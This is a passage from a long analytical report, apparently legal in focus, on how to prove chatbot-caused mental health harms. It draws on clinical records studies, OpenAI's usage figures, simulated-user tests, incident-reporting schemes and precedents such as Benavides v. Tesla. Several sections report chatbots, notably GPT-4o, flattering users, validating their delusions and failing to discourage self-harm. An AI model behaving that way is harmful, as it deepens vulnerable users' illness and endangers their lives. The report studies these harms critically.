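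Seventeen of the 28 patients whose psychosis seemed to get worse were in their first psychotic episode, a larger share than in the other two groups. Bergson and colleagues think people may be especially vulnerable early in the illness. Other possible explanations are that people who are becoming ill spend more time with chatbots, or that doctors ask new patients more about what they have been doing. The researchers concluded that a chatbot had set off symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three cases. In most of the others, a chatbot seemed to have validated distorted ideas the patient already had.

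Bergson and colleagues note that 24 of the 28 cases date from after May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model known for flattery. They add that their design can't establish causation. Most cases would probably be recent even if GPT-4o were no worse than other models, because more than half of the study period came after the release and many more people were using chatbots by the end of the period.

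Both studies relied on what doctors wrote down. Many patients never mention a chatbot, which would make the counts too low, and a doctor who has read about "AI psychosis" may be too quick to see it. Above all, neither study compared the rate of psychosis in chatbot users with the rate in similar people who don't use chatbots, so neither can estimate relative risk.

Individual cases can show how a chatbot might contribute to harm. Stanford HAI's *AI’s ‘Delusional Spirals’ (and What to Do About Them)* (2026) describes a study of 19 real transcripts in which chatbots amplified users' distorted beliefs. The transcripts are good evidence of a mechanism, one of Bradford Hill's considerations, but the researchers studied conversations that had gone wrong, so they can't show how often this happens. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, by contrast,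 the doctors did not consider the chatbot the main cause, although it had backed up the patient's delusions.

Some descriptions of this research overstate its findings. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026), a machine-written summary on an incident-tracking site, says the Danish researchers found that chatbots can worsen delusions, mania and suicidal thoughts. By contrast, *The Parallel Consultation*, a review for psychiatrists, concludes that the evidence "cannot establish that chatbot interaction causes or exacerbates psychosis."

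Søren Dinesen Østergaard, the psychiatrist who led the Danish work, accepts in Aarhus University's *New research* that knowledge is limited but argues that "we now know enough" to call chatbots risky for people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. That standard is sensible for a doctor who has to advise a patient today, and probably for a legislature, but a plaintiff would need more evidence.

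### Why OpenAI's count is not a count of injuries

In October 2025 OpenAI reported that 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania in a given week. That is about 560,000 people, which implies some 800 million weekly users. Diel and colleagues cite a second OpenAI figure of 0.15 percent, or more than a million people, for signs of severe distress such as suicidal thoughts. They point out that both figures come from the company's own automated classifiers, which no outsider has verified.

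Many of ChatGPT's 800 million users will be mentally ill for reasons unrelated to it, so the 560,000 figure should not be read as the number of people it has driven into psychosis or mania. The World Health Organization estimates that schizophrenia affects about 1 person in 300. If ChatGPT's users were typical of the world's population, about 2.7 million of them would have schizophrenia even if chatbots did not exist.

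OpenAI's figure doesn't establish how many cases ChatGPT caused, because that depends on how many of those 2.7 million people would show signs of psychosis in their messages in a given week anyway. Two invented fractions, both consistent with the figure, illustrate the problem. If one in five would, that makes 533,000 people, nearly all of the roughly 560,000 in OpenAI's count, and ChatGPT would have caused almost none of the cases. If one in ten would, the expected number falls to 267,000, which leaves 293,000 people whose symptoms might be due to ChatGPT. The relative risk would then be about 2.1, enough to satisfy even a court that requires a doubling of risk.

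The true background rate is harder to estimate than this. Adding bipolar disorder would raise it, because the count includes mania. ChatGPT's users may be healthier than the general population, which would lower it. The classifiers will miss people who hide their delusions, and will flag some who were only asking about a relative. Some users in the count may have got good advice that week. Multiplying the weekly number by 52 would not give a yearly total, because many of the same people probably appear every week.

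Bergson and colleagues' Vanderbilt figure of 0.013 percent doesn't really match OpenAI's, although they write that it "converges with" it. OpenAI's percentage is five times as high and is based on signs of illness in one week of messages. The Vanderbilt percentage is the share of patients whose notes, over more than three years, linked a chatbot to worse psychosis.

OpenAI could learn much more by comparing the same users before and after it moves them to a less flattering model, and plaintiffs might obtain that comparison in discovery. The published figures are relevant to a different element of a lawsuit, namely what the company should have foreseen and whom it should have warned. They show that by October 2025 it knew that hundreds of thousands of people with possible psychosis or mania were using ChatGPT every week.

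### Tests with simulated users

Researchers can also test chatbots without putting anyone at risk, by having a script or another AI play a vulnerable person. For *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (2026), Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues invented a user who comes to believe that reality is a computer simulation. They tested models at the start of the conversation, after 50 turns and after all 116. 404 Media reports that GPT-4o, Grok and Gemini gave the riskiest replies, while GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 were safer. The much better results from some models suggest that a safer design is feasible.

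Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) built a test, DelusionEval, from 589 real conversation histories of 18 people who reported psychological harm. The test gives a model one of these histories and records how it replies to the next message. When a user expressed suicidal thoughts, models failed to discourage self-harm 30.0 percent of the time. When models were given another 350 earlier messages, the rate rose to 41.1 percent. Newer models were not reliably better than older ones, so the results of Nicholls and colleagues look less reassuring.

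The length of the conversation therefore matters a great deal, but many tests are short. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) reports 810 simulated conversations with nine models, covering five kinds of vulnerability, but each conversation lasted at most ten turns. A chatbot that passed such a test could still fail on the hundredth message.

Tests can also measure the wrong thing. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) reports how often models give direct answers to 30 questions related to suicide. The GPT-5 models answered directly more often than Ash, a mental health chatbot. But clinicians rate some of these questions as much riskier than others, and a direct answer to a harmless one may be what a worried parent needs.

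A simulated user also can't be injured. *AI Psychosis* (2026), which describes simulated conversations based on old Reddit posts, warns that its scores measure language related to delusions, not the delusions themselves. Two language models in conversation may push each other in directions a person would not go. Researchers mostly test models through the programming interface that software developers use, and *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) points out that they almost never test the apps in which people hold these conversations.

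These tests are therefore much better evidence of a defect than of causation. They can show that a chatbot tends to encourage a suicidal user, but not how many real users would have lived if it had replied differently.

### Which findings are about products that still exist?

Much of the most alarming evidence concerns GPT-4o, which OpenAI removed from ChatGPT in February 2026. GPT-4o did badly in the simulated conversations, the trial that Florida cites used it, and the first suits against OpenAI concern it. Even GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, the safer models in the test by Nicholls and colleagues, now have successors.

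OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o hardly matters to a claim by someone injured in 2025, because the claim concerns the model that person used. It matters much more when a state seeks an order about future conduct, as Florida does, because OpenAI can fairly answer that tests of a retired model don't show how the current one behaves. This objection applies less to the trial by Zhao and colleagues, whose participants gave up whichever AI assistants they were using in mid-2026.

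### How strong is the case for general causation?

The grades below rate only the evidence that chatbots can cause each harm in some people. "Strong" means a large randomized trial with a clear result. "Suggestive" means either a trial with real weaknesses or consistent observations together with a believable mechanism. "Thin" means the evidence is mostly individual cases, counts or tests without human subjects, or the better studies found no effect.

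| Alleged harm | Evidence | Reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional attachment to a chatbot | Strong | Chance decided how warm a model 2,028 people got, and warmer models produced more attachment. Attachment alone may not count as an injury. |
| Dependence that damages health or daily life | Thin | Kirk and colleagues found a pattern of wanting more and liking less, but no effect on health after a month. |
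| Loneliness | Suggestive | People who gave up AI became slightly less lonely, but more of the comparison group dropped out. The small Replika trial found no effect, and surveys disagree. |
| Less satisfying relationships because of flattery | Suggestive | One large trial found a small effect on an exploratory measure. |
| Lower general wellbeing | Thin | Trials lasting two to four weeks found no overall effect. The year-long survey of Character.AI users found a small indirect link and lost most of its participants. |
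| Worse delusions in people already ill or becoming ill | Suggestive | Doctors in two countries recorded such cases, and transcripts and tests show a mechanism. Neither records study compared users with similar non-users. |
| New psychosis in previously healthy people | Thin | The Vanderbilt team identified only three such cases, and other causes are hard to exclude. |
| Suicide and self-harm | Thin | Tests show that chatbots sometimes fail to discourage self-harm, but they don't show whether users harm themselves more often than similar non-users. |

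## Where can a systematic record of AI harms come from?

Several grades in that table are low because nobody outside the companies can count both the people harmed and the people who used the product. To calculate a rate of harm, researchers must divide the number of harms by the number of users or uses, and few of the available sources supply that denominator.

| Source | What it captures | What it misses | Denominator |
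|---|---|---|---|
| Public incident databases | Events that reached the news or that somebody submitted | Harm that stays private, and most details of the product and the person | None |
| Serious-incident reports under the EU's AI Act | Deaths, serious injuries and some other harms linked to high-risk systems | Other systems, and harm the company doesn't hear of or doesn't link to its product | Not required |
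| California's frontier-model reports | Critical safety incidents | Nearly all injuries to individual users | Not required |
| California's companion-chatbot reports | How often a chatbot referred users to crisis services | Crises the chatbot failed to notice, and what happened to the users | Not required |
| Company conversation logs | Every message and when it was sent | Diagnoses, life offline and people who don't use the product | Yes, for users |
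| Conversations donated by users | Long conversations, sometimes with a medical history | People who don't volunteer | Only the number of volunteers |
| Outside audits | How a model replies under fixed conditions | Injuries to real people | The number of tests, not of users |
| Internal documents from discovery | What the company knew, tested and counted | Anything it never measured or can keep privileged | Sometimes |

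### Databases and mandatory reports

The Responsible AI Collaborative, a nonprofit, runs the AI Incident Database. Members of the public submit reports, mostly news articles, and editors group them by incident. The OECD's AI incident monitor uses software to find and classify news stories. Both can help researchers notice a new kind of harm early. But if chatbot entries double in a year, the cause might be more harm, more users or more interest from journalists. Several articles may also repeat a single allegation from one lawsuit.

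A record can come from mandatory reports, which don't depend on journalists. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to report a serious incident to national authorities, generally within 15 days of learning of it, or 10 days if somebody has died. The provider must report once it has established a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The company therefore makes the first judgment about causation, and it is most likely to leave out the disputed cases, which researchers need most. There may also be few reports for some time because the Act's high-risk requirements have been delayed.

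California's Senate Bill 53, passed in 2025, requires developers of the most capable general models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. But the law mostly concerns catastrophes, such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. One teenager's suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot would not normally qualify. The reports are also exempt from the state's public-records law, so an injured person can't get them through a records request.

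Senate Bill 243, the companion-chatbot law, is more relevant to the injuries in the lawsuits. From July 2027, operators must report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. That number will be hard to interpret. An operator whose chatbot never recognized a suicidal user would report zero, and a rise could mean that more users are in crisis, that the app has grown or that the chatbot has got better at recognizing distress.

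### What crash reports on driver assistance include

The United States has had mandatory reporting for one kind of automated product since June 2021, when the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) ordered companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or driver assistance. Driver assistance systems steer and control speed while a person supervises. A crash may have to be reported if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. For driver assistance, the crash must also be serious, for example because someone died or an airbag inflated.

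The form has fields for the car's make, model and year, the date and place, the road, weather and lighting, the speed, what the car hit, how badly people were hurt, the software version and a short narrative. Tesla has asked NHTSA to treat the version and narrative as confidential, so the public file omits two of the fields a plaintiff would want most.

The 30-second rule is better than Article 73's test because the company doesn't have to judge whether its system caused the crash. A similar rule for chatbots might require a report whenever a company learns that someone died by suicide or entered a psychiatric hospital within 30 days of using its product. For a product with hundreds of millions of users, most of those reports would describe coincidences, but they would still be more useful to researchers than a set the company had already filtered.

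Companies can report only the crashes they hear about. Senator Markey's office noted in a letter that Tesla's automated reporting gets no data when a crash destroys the car's communications equipment, so the most serious crashes may be undercounted. A company whose cars transmit crash data may also report more crashes than a rival whose cars don't. Chatbot companies have a similar problem, since their logs look much the same whether a user has died, gone to a hospital or lost interest.

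The order also doesn't supply the number of miles people drive with each system on. If one system had 300 crashes in 3 billion miles and another had 30 in 100 million, the second would have a tenth as many crashes but three times the crash rate. Even those rates would be misleading if drivers used the first system mostly on highways and the second mostly in cities.

### Getting past the hearsay rule

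A lawyer who wants to use such records at trial first has to deal with hearsay, an out-of-court statement offered as proof that it is true. A newspaper story in an incident database usually contains two layers of hearsay, because neither the journalist nor the relative quoted in the story is in court to be cross-examined.

Federal Rule of Evidence 803(8) makes an exception to the hearsay rule for public records. In a civil case, it covers factual findings from an agency's legally authorized investigation, unless the other side shows that they are untrustworthy. A company's report does not become an agency finding just because the agency files it. But a plaintiff can usually offer the report against the company that wrote it, because a party's own statements are not hearsay when its opponent offers them against it.

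The hearsay rule often doesn't keep chat logs out of evidence. If a chatbot told a man that his neighbors were spies, his lawyer would offer the message to show what the chatbot wrote, not to prove that the neighbors were spies. The man's own messages can often be admitted as evidence of his state of mind at the time. His lawyer still has to show that the log is authentic.

A plaintiff can also offer a complaint just to prove that the company received it. The hearsay rule doesn't apply to this use, which lawyers call notice, because the complaint doesn't have to be true. Notice was important in the best-known trial over Tesla's Autopilot.

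### The other crashes in Benavides v. Tesla

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and bent to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it. Angulo and Benavides's family sued, and they wanted the jury to hear about 232 other crashes.

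In federal courts in Florida, a party who offers other incidents to show a design defect must prove that they are substantially similar to the one at issue and not too remote in time. Their value as evidence must also outweigh the risk of prejudice or confusion. Judge Beth Bloom asked for eight facts about each crash, and in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Order on Admissibility of Other Accidents* (2025) she listed them:

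1. the year and model of the vehicle;
2. the date;
3. any difference between its Autopilot and McGee's;
4. whether Autopilot was on;
5. the type of collision;
6. the alleged defect;
7. a basis for admitting the crash that isn't hearsay;
8. anything else that would help her compare the two.

The plaintiffs gave details of three crashes, and Bloom admitted evidence of all three. Tesla objected that none of those drivers had been pressing the accelerator or reaching for a dropped object, as McGee had been. Bloom answered that all of them had been distracted despite Tesla's monitoring system, and that the jury could decide how much the differences mattered.

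For the other 229 crashes, the plaintiffs said little more than that Autopilot was on and the driver was inattentive. They gave no models or dates and did not describe what the cars had hit. Bloom excluded all of them because she couldn't tell whether the differences were important.

Bloom partly changed her mind a week later, during the trial. In an investigation of Autopilot, NHTSA had identified 211 of the crashes as frontal collisions with something in the car's path. In her *Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Reconsideration* (2025), she allowed evidence of those that happened before McGee's crash, but only to show that Tesla had notice of a problem. Courts relax the similarity rule for that purpose, so the plaintiffs had to show a similar defect rather than nearly identical crashes. NHTSA and Tesla had both described driver inattention as a problem across all models, which helped the plaintiffs.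 Bloom allowed evidence of the remaining 18 crashes only to the extent that Tesla had admitted them in written answers.

Bloom suggested in a footnote that warnings Tesla received after McGee bought his car might also be relevant, because Tesla can update its cars remotely. A chatbot company can also change its product on any day, so by the same reasoning, a complaint received any time before an injury could count as notice.

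Bloom also barred the reports of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes to prevent new ones. Congress has forbidden their use in damages suits so that investigators can write freely and litigants have no reason to lobby them. Individual investigators' factual reports are still allowed. Lawmakers who set up a similar board for AI would also have to choose between protecting candid investigations and giving injured people evidence.

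There may be too many incidents to present in one trial, even if each is documented in detail. In a Georgia suit over a fatal Ford rollover, the plaintiffs asked to present evidence of 110 similar crashes, and the judge allowed 50 (Curley, 2025, *Ford Fails To Block Evidence Of Other Crashes In Death Trial*).

### The verdict and the appeal

In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 percent responsible for the crash. The jury awarded $19.5 million to Benavides's estate, $23.1 million to Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026.

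The other crashes helped show what Tesla knew, but not why McGee's car crashed. In its request for a new trial, Tesla (2025) argued that McGee alone was to blame, because he had his foot on the accelerator and his hands on the wheel and had never read the manual. OpenAI's misuse defense in the Raine case is much the same.

Tesla also complained about evidence of how it had handled the car's data after the crash. The plaintiffs accused it of a cover-up. Tesla replied that their own experts had found the data intact and learned much from it. Bloom ruled that the issue was irrelevant to punitive damages, but let the plaintiffs argue that Tesla's handling of the data showed "consciousness of guilt" about the defects. One of the plaintiffs' experts later told the press that she thought the jury had awarded punitive damages because of the data. Juries don't give reasons, so nobody can say whether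 she was right or how much the crash history mattered.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending. Business groups argue in the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) that no car sold in 2019 would have prevented the crash. They fear that manufacturers will leave out new safety features if including one exposes them to claims that they should have added more. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, also wants the verdict thrown out, or the punitive damages cut to about $128 million, three times the compensatory damages. Uthmeier is suing OpenAI for defective design, among other things. His two positions may be consistent, since McGee ignored several warnings, but OpenAI's lawyers will probably quote his Tesla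 brief.

### Who controls the evidence?

The plaintiffs in Benavides could use a federal agency's investigation. Someone injured by a chatbot usually has to get the evidence from the company. Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026), in *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, studied disputes over AI and older automated systems, and identified seven things that one side typically has and the other lacks:

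- the model itself;
- the data used to train and test it;
- documents about its design;
- logs of how people use it;
- technical expertise;
- computing power;
- the software tools needed to run tests.

The term "privatization of proof" describes a trap in which a court won't order disclosure until the plaintiff shows a need for it, and the plaintiff can't show the need without disclosure.

A plaintiff who wins access to one chatbot may help people who sue over another. The clearest example of such help comes from criminal cases involving TrueAllele, a program that interprets DNA samples. Defendants sought its source code in 24 proceedings, and courts refused in 21. In State v. Pickett, a New Jersey court ordered disclosure, partly because an audit of a similar program had revealed an undocumented design choice that overstated the likelihood of guilt. The auditors had that program's code only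 because another judge had ordered its release.

Using conversation logs as evidence can also compromise other people's privacy. In the New York Times's copyright suit against OpenAI, the court ordered the company to keep users' conversations, even ones they had deleted. Sam Altman objected and called for something like an "AI privilege". The order to keep new conversations ended in September 2025, but the court later made OpenAI hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. Altman's worry is reasonable, because people tell chatbots things they would not want a newspaper's lawyers to read. However, Cen and colleagues note that OpenAI has used people's conversations for training.

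Their main proposal starts from the idea that one kind of access can often replace another. A family that can't get a model's internal code might learn enough from its test results, its design documents and a chance to run their son's messages through the model. Under the proposal, a judge would handle a disputed request in three steps.

1. Ask whether the plaintiff could prove the claim with what they already have, or could not prove it even with everything the company has. If either is true, refuse.
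2. Compare the request with a baseline, the least access that would let the plaintiff reproduce the elements of the claim. Allow it if (benefit of request ÷ risk of request) ≥ (benefit of baseline ÷ risk of baseline). The benefit is the plaintiff's and the risk is the company's.
3. Let the company offer a substitute that is just as useful and has at least as good a ratio, such as supervised testing. It could even choose to let the jury assume that the missing evidence would have hurt it.

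The last option resembles the EU's presumption against a company that refuses disclosure. The ratio test in the second step favors narrow requests, so it could block the data needed to calculate how often a harm occurs. Suppose that running the son's messages through the old model has a benefit of 40 and a risk of 10, a ratio of 4. A sample of other users' conversations, which would show how often the model encourages self-harm, has a benefit of 90 and a risk of 30, a ratio of 3. The judge would refuse the sample even though it is more than twice as useful. Judges would also have to invent the numbers for benefit and risk.

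### Lessons from discovery

The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research center at Georgetown University, works on the same problem for lawyers who sue technology platforms. The institute and its partners reviewed about 140 documents from ten cases for *Litigating Platform Design* (2025), a working draft.

Much of the dispute was over definitions and dates. In the social media litigation, the judge set a separate starting date for each feature, including 2006 for Facebook's news feed and 2009 for endless scrolling. The plaintiffs also got some documents about foreign versions of the apps. A company will find it hard to argue that a safer design is impossible if it already sells one in another country.

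Courts have treated safety tests inconsistently. One ordered the game company Roblox to produce documents about outside organizations' evaluations of its safety for children, while Workday's bias tests stayed privileged. Injured users may therefore have a better chance of obtaining tests that outsiders ran.

Plaintiffs also lose evidence by waiting. In Griffith v. TikTok, a case about data on people who had never joined the app, TikTok kept deleting the data after 14 days during the suit. The court had required TikTok to preserve only a one-day sample. The court refused to punish TikTok because the plaintiffs hadn't shown that the deleted data differed from the sample.

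Companies' disclosures, whether voluntary or to regulators, may also be incomplete. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Litigating Technology Design* describes a report on the gap between what Snap and YouTube have said publicly about risks to minors and what emerged in discovery in American lawsuits. A related project, described in *Mapping the Use of Empirical Evidence in Digital Platform Litigation* (2025), will run until fall 2027 and examine whether courts correctly interpret the research they cite.

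### What should a report of harm contain?

Bloom's eight facts are a good starting point for recording chatbot injuries, but they omit the injured person's health and the number of users. A minimum protocol would have seven items.

1. **Case definition.** Decide in advance what counts as a case, such as a first hospital admission for psychosis. Leave chatbot use out of the definition. Otherwise non-users could never be cases, and there would be nothing to compare.
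2. **Model version.** Record the product, the model and the dates of any change, and whether features such as memory or voice were on.
3. **Full transcript.** Save every conversation from the period with its times, not just the alarming parts, and ask about other chatbots.
4. **Timing.** Record when use began, when symptoms began and how each changed. Note when anyone told the company.
5. **Prior condition.** List earlier diagnoses, medication, drug use, sleep problems and family history, with the source for each.
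6. **Denominator.** Count similar people who did and didn't use the product over the same period, and the cases in each group.
7. **Preservation.** Keep the original files with a digital fingerprint, a code that changes if anybody alters them. Ask the company in writing to keep the account data and the model.

In a hypothetical case, a man reports to a public database that a chatbot told his sister her coworkers were spying on her, and that she is now in the hospital. He attaches five screenshots.

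The patient's hospital belongs to a network that records every first admission for psychosis. Hers was on March 14, so the network counts her as a case whether or not the chatbot contributed. Her brother thinks she used "the newest version", but her chatbot account shows that the company replaced the model on February 20, in the middle of her conversations.

The full transcript has 1,900 messages. She first mentioned her coworkers on February 3, and the old model twice suggested innocent explanations. Four days after the change, the new model agreed with her and advised her to write down their license plates. The screenshots all come from after the change, so a reader who saw only those would think the chatbot had given her the idea. The full transcript weakens her claim that the chatbot started her delusion but greatly strengthens her claim that the new model made it worse.

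She had stopped sleeping well in late January, before she mentioned the coworkers. Her brother wrote to the company's support address on March 2, twelve days before her admission. Her records show depression at 19 but no previous psychosis, and her father has bipolar disorder. The company will argue that she would have become ill anyway.

The network serves 400,000 adults and estimates from a survey that 150,000 of them use this chatbot. In a year, 36 of the users had a first admission for psychosis (2.4 per 10,000), compared with 50 of the 250,000 others (2.0 per 10,000), a relative risk of 1.2. If the groups are otherwise alike, about 6 of the 36 cases are beyond the number expected without the chatbot, but there is no way to tell from the figures whether hers is one of them. With so few cases, chance could also explain the difference.

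Her brother exports her account and saves the fingerprint, and a lawyer asks the company to keep both models. If it does, an expert can run her February messages through each model many times and compare the replies. If the old model is gone, the expert will have only the two real conversations, and the company can say they differed by chance.

His March 2 email may be most useful to other people. If the new model encourages another user's delusion in April, that user's lawyer could offer the email to show that the company had notice, and would have to show only that the defects were similar. To use the sister's case as proof of the defect itself, the lawyer would need the model version, the transcript and the dates. The brother's original post included none of these, so a judge would have about as little information as Bloom had when she excluded the 229 crashes.

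## How can evidence gathered for lawsuits be kept reliable?

In the example of the delusional sister, her lawyer would want to show the jury what the new model wrote and leave out her poor sleep in January. The company's lawyer would want to do the reverse. Brandeis likewise chose reports that supported his case. Courts expect lawyers to be selective and rely on each side to supply what the other omits, but this works less well if the expert witnesses are partisan too.

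### Experts who know who hired them

The psychologists Daniel Murrie and Marcus Boccaccini tested whether working forensic experts favor the side that hires them. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*, they offered 118 forensic psychiatrists and psychologists a two-day workshop on assessing sexually violent offenders. In exchange, the experts agreed to do some paid consulting. *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* reports that 108 of them then scored the same offenders' files, and those who believed they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores than those who believed they were working for the defense. The largest gap was 0.85 standard deviations. At that size, the average prosecution expert scores an offender higher than about 80 percent of defense experts do.

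Otzipka and Volbert (2026) report in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* that the gap was larger on the test that left more to the expert's judgment. The effect was milder in their own experiment, in which 159 German psychologists and psychology students assessed a witness in a child abuse case. Those working for the defense put more stress on the evidence against the witness, but the hiring side didn't significantly affect how credible they rated the witness's statement. A structured method for comparing rival explanations made no significant difference either. The participants earned a voucher worth five or seven euros, so they had much less reason to please a client than a real expert has.

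Neither experiment involved epidemiologists, but Bradford Hill's considerations also leave experts plenty of room for judgment. Telling experts to be careful probably won't prevent bias, because they notice it more in their colleagues than in themselves, according to *Improving Criminal Responsibility Determinations Using Structured Professional Judgment*.

Lawyers also choose their experts. If nine in ten psychiatrists doubt that chatbots cause psychosis in healthy people, a plaintiff's lawyer can keep looking until they find one who doesn't. The jury then hears one expert on each side, even though psychiatrists are split nine to one.

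Lawyers can choose which studies a court sees. Federal rules usually protect the work of a consultant who won't testify from disclosure, so a lawyer could commission five studies and show the court only the most favorable one. If a chatbot is harmless and each study has an independent 5 percent chance of wrongly finding harm, the chance that at least one of the five will do so is about 23 percent.

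When the Daubert case returned to his appeals court in 1995, Judge Alex Kozinski wrote that judges should ask whether an expert's opinion grew out of research done independently of the lawsuit. It's a sensible question, but people injured by a new product may find that nobody has done any independent research.

### Research that companies pay for

Companies face the same temptations and have more money. In December 1953, after researchers had linked smoking to lung cancer, the heads of the main American cigarette companies met in New York. The next month they published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers, promising to pay for research through a new committee. The committee, later called the Council for Tobacco Research, spent about $300 million over four decades.

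The first scientific director of the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, Clarence Cook Little, was a respected geneticist, and many of the committee's grants went to competent scientists at good universities. But these scientists mostly studied how cancer and other diseases arise in general, and seldom whether cigarettes cause them. Meanwhile, the cigarette companies could tell the public that the question was still open. Someone who checked each study for errors might have found few, because the bias was in the choice of questions.

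The companies' lawyers also picked "special projects" that might produce useful results or friendly witnesses. One scientist, Freddy Homburger, exposed hamsters to smoke under a contract with the council. He later said the council had pressed him not to call the resulting growths cancer and had threatened his funding. In 2006 Judge Gladys Kessler ruled that the companies had conspired to deceive the public, in part through the council.

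A company can also stop a study before it is finished. The Tech Oversight Project (2025), a campaign group, summarizes court filings about a Meta study in which people who gave up Facebook and Instagram for a week reported less anxiety, depression and loneliness. Meta stopped the study and didn't publish the results. One employee asked whether this would look like tobacco companies "doing research and knowing cigs were bad" and keeping it to themselves. Meta has said it stopped the study because the method was flawed. That may be true, since people who expect to feel better without Instagram may report that they do. But outsiders could judge this better if Meta had published the study.

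Platformer's *Meta settles with the states over child safety failures* describes testimony by George Volichenko, a data scientist who worked on teenagers' wellbeing at Instagram. He had told his manager that hardly anyone used the safety tools. The manager reportedly replied that he shouldn't worry, because the team existed partly to protect Meta from lawsuits.

Research backed by a company can still produce findings that hurt it. OpenAI, for example, helped run the four-week ChatGPT trial that Florida now cites against it. But companies have a reason to avoid such research, because plaintiffs can obtain the results through discovery. Meta sharply cut back its internal research and data sharing after a former employee, Frances Haugen, leaked its documents in 2021, according to Platformer. Courts can reduce the incentive to avoid research by treating a failure to test as evidence of negligence.

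### Breast implants: verdicts before studies

American surgeons had been using silicone breast implants for almost thirty years when a San Francisco jury awarded Mariann Hopkins $7.3 million in December 1991. She blamed Dow Corning's implants for an autoimmune disease of her connective tissue. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) restricted silicone implants a few months later because the manufacturers had not shown that they were safe. Many women understandably concluded that the FDA had found that implants caused disease, but it had not.

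Thousands of suits followed. In late 1992 a Houston jury awarded another woman $25 million, and by the spring of 1994 the manufacturers had agreed to a settlement of about $4.25 billion. More than 400,000 women registered for it.

The first large controlled study came out that June. Researchers at the Mayo Clinic compared 749 women who had implants with 1,498 similar women who didn't. Five women in the first group and ten in the second developed a connective tissue disease, the same rate in both. With so few cases, the study alone could not rule out a doubled risk, but larger studies soon showed that a big effect was very unlikely. Plaintiffs' lawyers pointed out that a plastic surgeons' foundation had helped pay for the Mayo study. They also demanded so many records from its lead author, Sherine Gabriel, that she complained the demands were hampering her research.

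Dow Corning filed for bankruptcy in 1995, and the settlement collapsed. In 1996 Judge Sam Pointer, who oversaw the federal cases, appointed four scientists to review the evidence. They specialized in immunology, epidemiology, toxicology and rheumatology, and neither side had hired them. Two years later they reported that the research did not show that silicone breast implants cause connective tissue disease. In 1999 a committee of the Institute of Medicine reached the same conclusion about systemic disease in general. It also found that implants often rupture, harden or become infected, and that many women need further surgery.

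The panel's own neutrality came into question when plaintiffs learned that one member had financial dealings with Bristol-Myers Squibb, a defendant, while serving on the panel. Pointer found no bias and kept the report.

The manufacturers also bear some responsibility. They had sold the implants for decades without doing the studies that would have answered the question, though they were in the best position to do them. A negative finding also applies only to the harms researchers looked for. In 2011 the FDA reported a possible link between implants and a rare lymphoma, which later research tied mainly to implants with a textured surface.

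### C8: a study before the verdicts

DuPont used PFOA, also called C8, at its Washington Works plant in West Virginia, and the chemical got into the drinking water of six districts along the Ohio River. Residents filed a class action in 2001 and settled with DuPont for $107 million in November 2004, before trial (Frisbee, Brooks and colleagues, 2009, *The C8 Health Project*).

The settlement left the scientific question to three epidemiologists whom both sides accepted. For each disease, they had to decide whether a link with PFOA was more probable than not. If they found a link, DuPont would not dispute that PFOA can cause that disease in the people the settlement covered. If they didn't, those people could not sue over that disease. Both sides agreed to these terms without knowing which side would benefit.

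A new company, Brookmar, collected data from 69,030 people in 13 months. Each person got $150 for completing a health survey and another $250 for giving blood, which would total about $27.6 million if everyone did both. The payments brought in about 80 percent of the districts' current residents, so the researchers had much less reason to worry that only sick or angry people had taken part.

Several details of the design made the data more trustworthy.

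- **Exposure.** PFOA stays in the blood for years, with a half-life of about three and a half, so a test could detect exposure that people knew nothing about. Levels ranged from the ordinary American background to very high, according to *Perfluoroalkyl Substance Serum Concentrations and Cholesterol Absorption-Inhibiting Medication Ezetimibe*, which allowed researchers to compare neighbors with each other.
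- **Blinding.** People did not know their own PFOA levels when they enrolled, as *Serum Perfluorinated Compound Concentration and Attention Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder in Children* notes. They had an interest in reporting illness, but couldn't fit their answers to their exposure.
- **Diagnoses.** Staff checked 18 kinds of reported diagnosis against medical records.
- **A second laboratory.** Brookmar sent duplicate samples to another laboratory, whose results differed from the first one's by about 30 percent in the early months. The first laboratory traced the error to its calibration samples, and technicians retested about 25,000 people's stored blood.

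The panel then conducted 11 studies of its own over five years, according to *Ulcerative Colitis and Perfluorooctanoic Acid (PFOA) in a Highly Exposed Population*. *Perfluorooctanoic Acid (PFOA) Exposures and Incident Cancers among Adults* reports that 74 percent of the adults agreed to further contact and 82 percent of those took part, which is about 61 percent of the original group. These participants closely resembled the original group in age, sex, education and PFOA levels.

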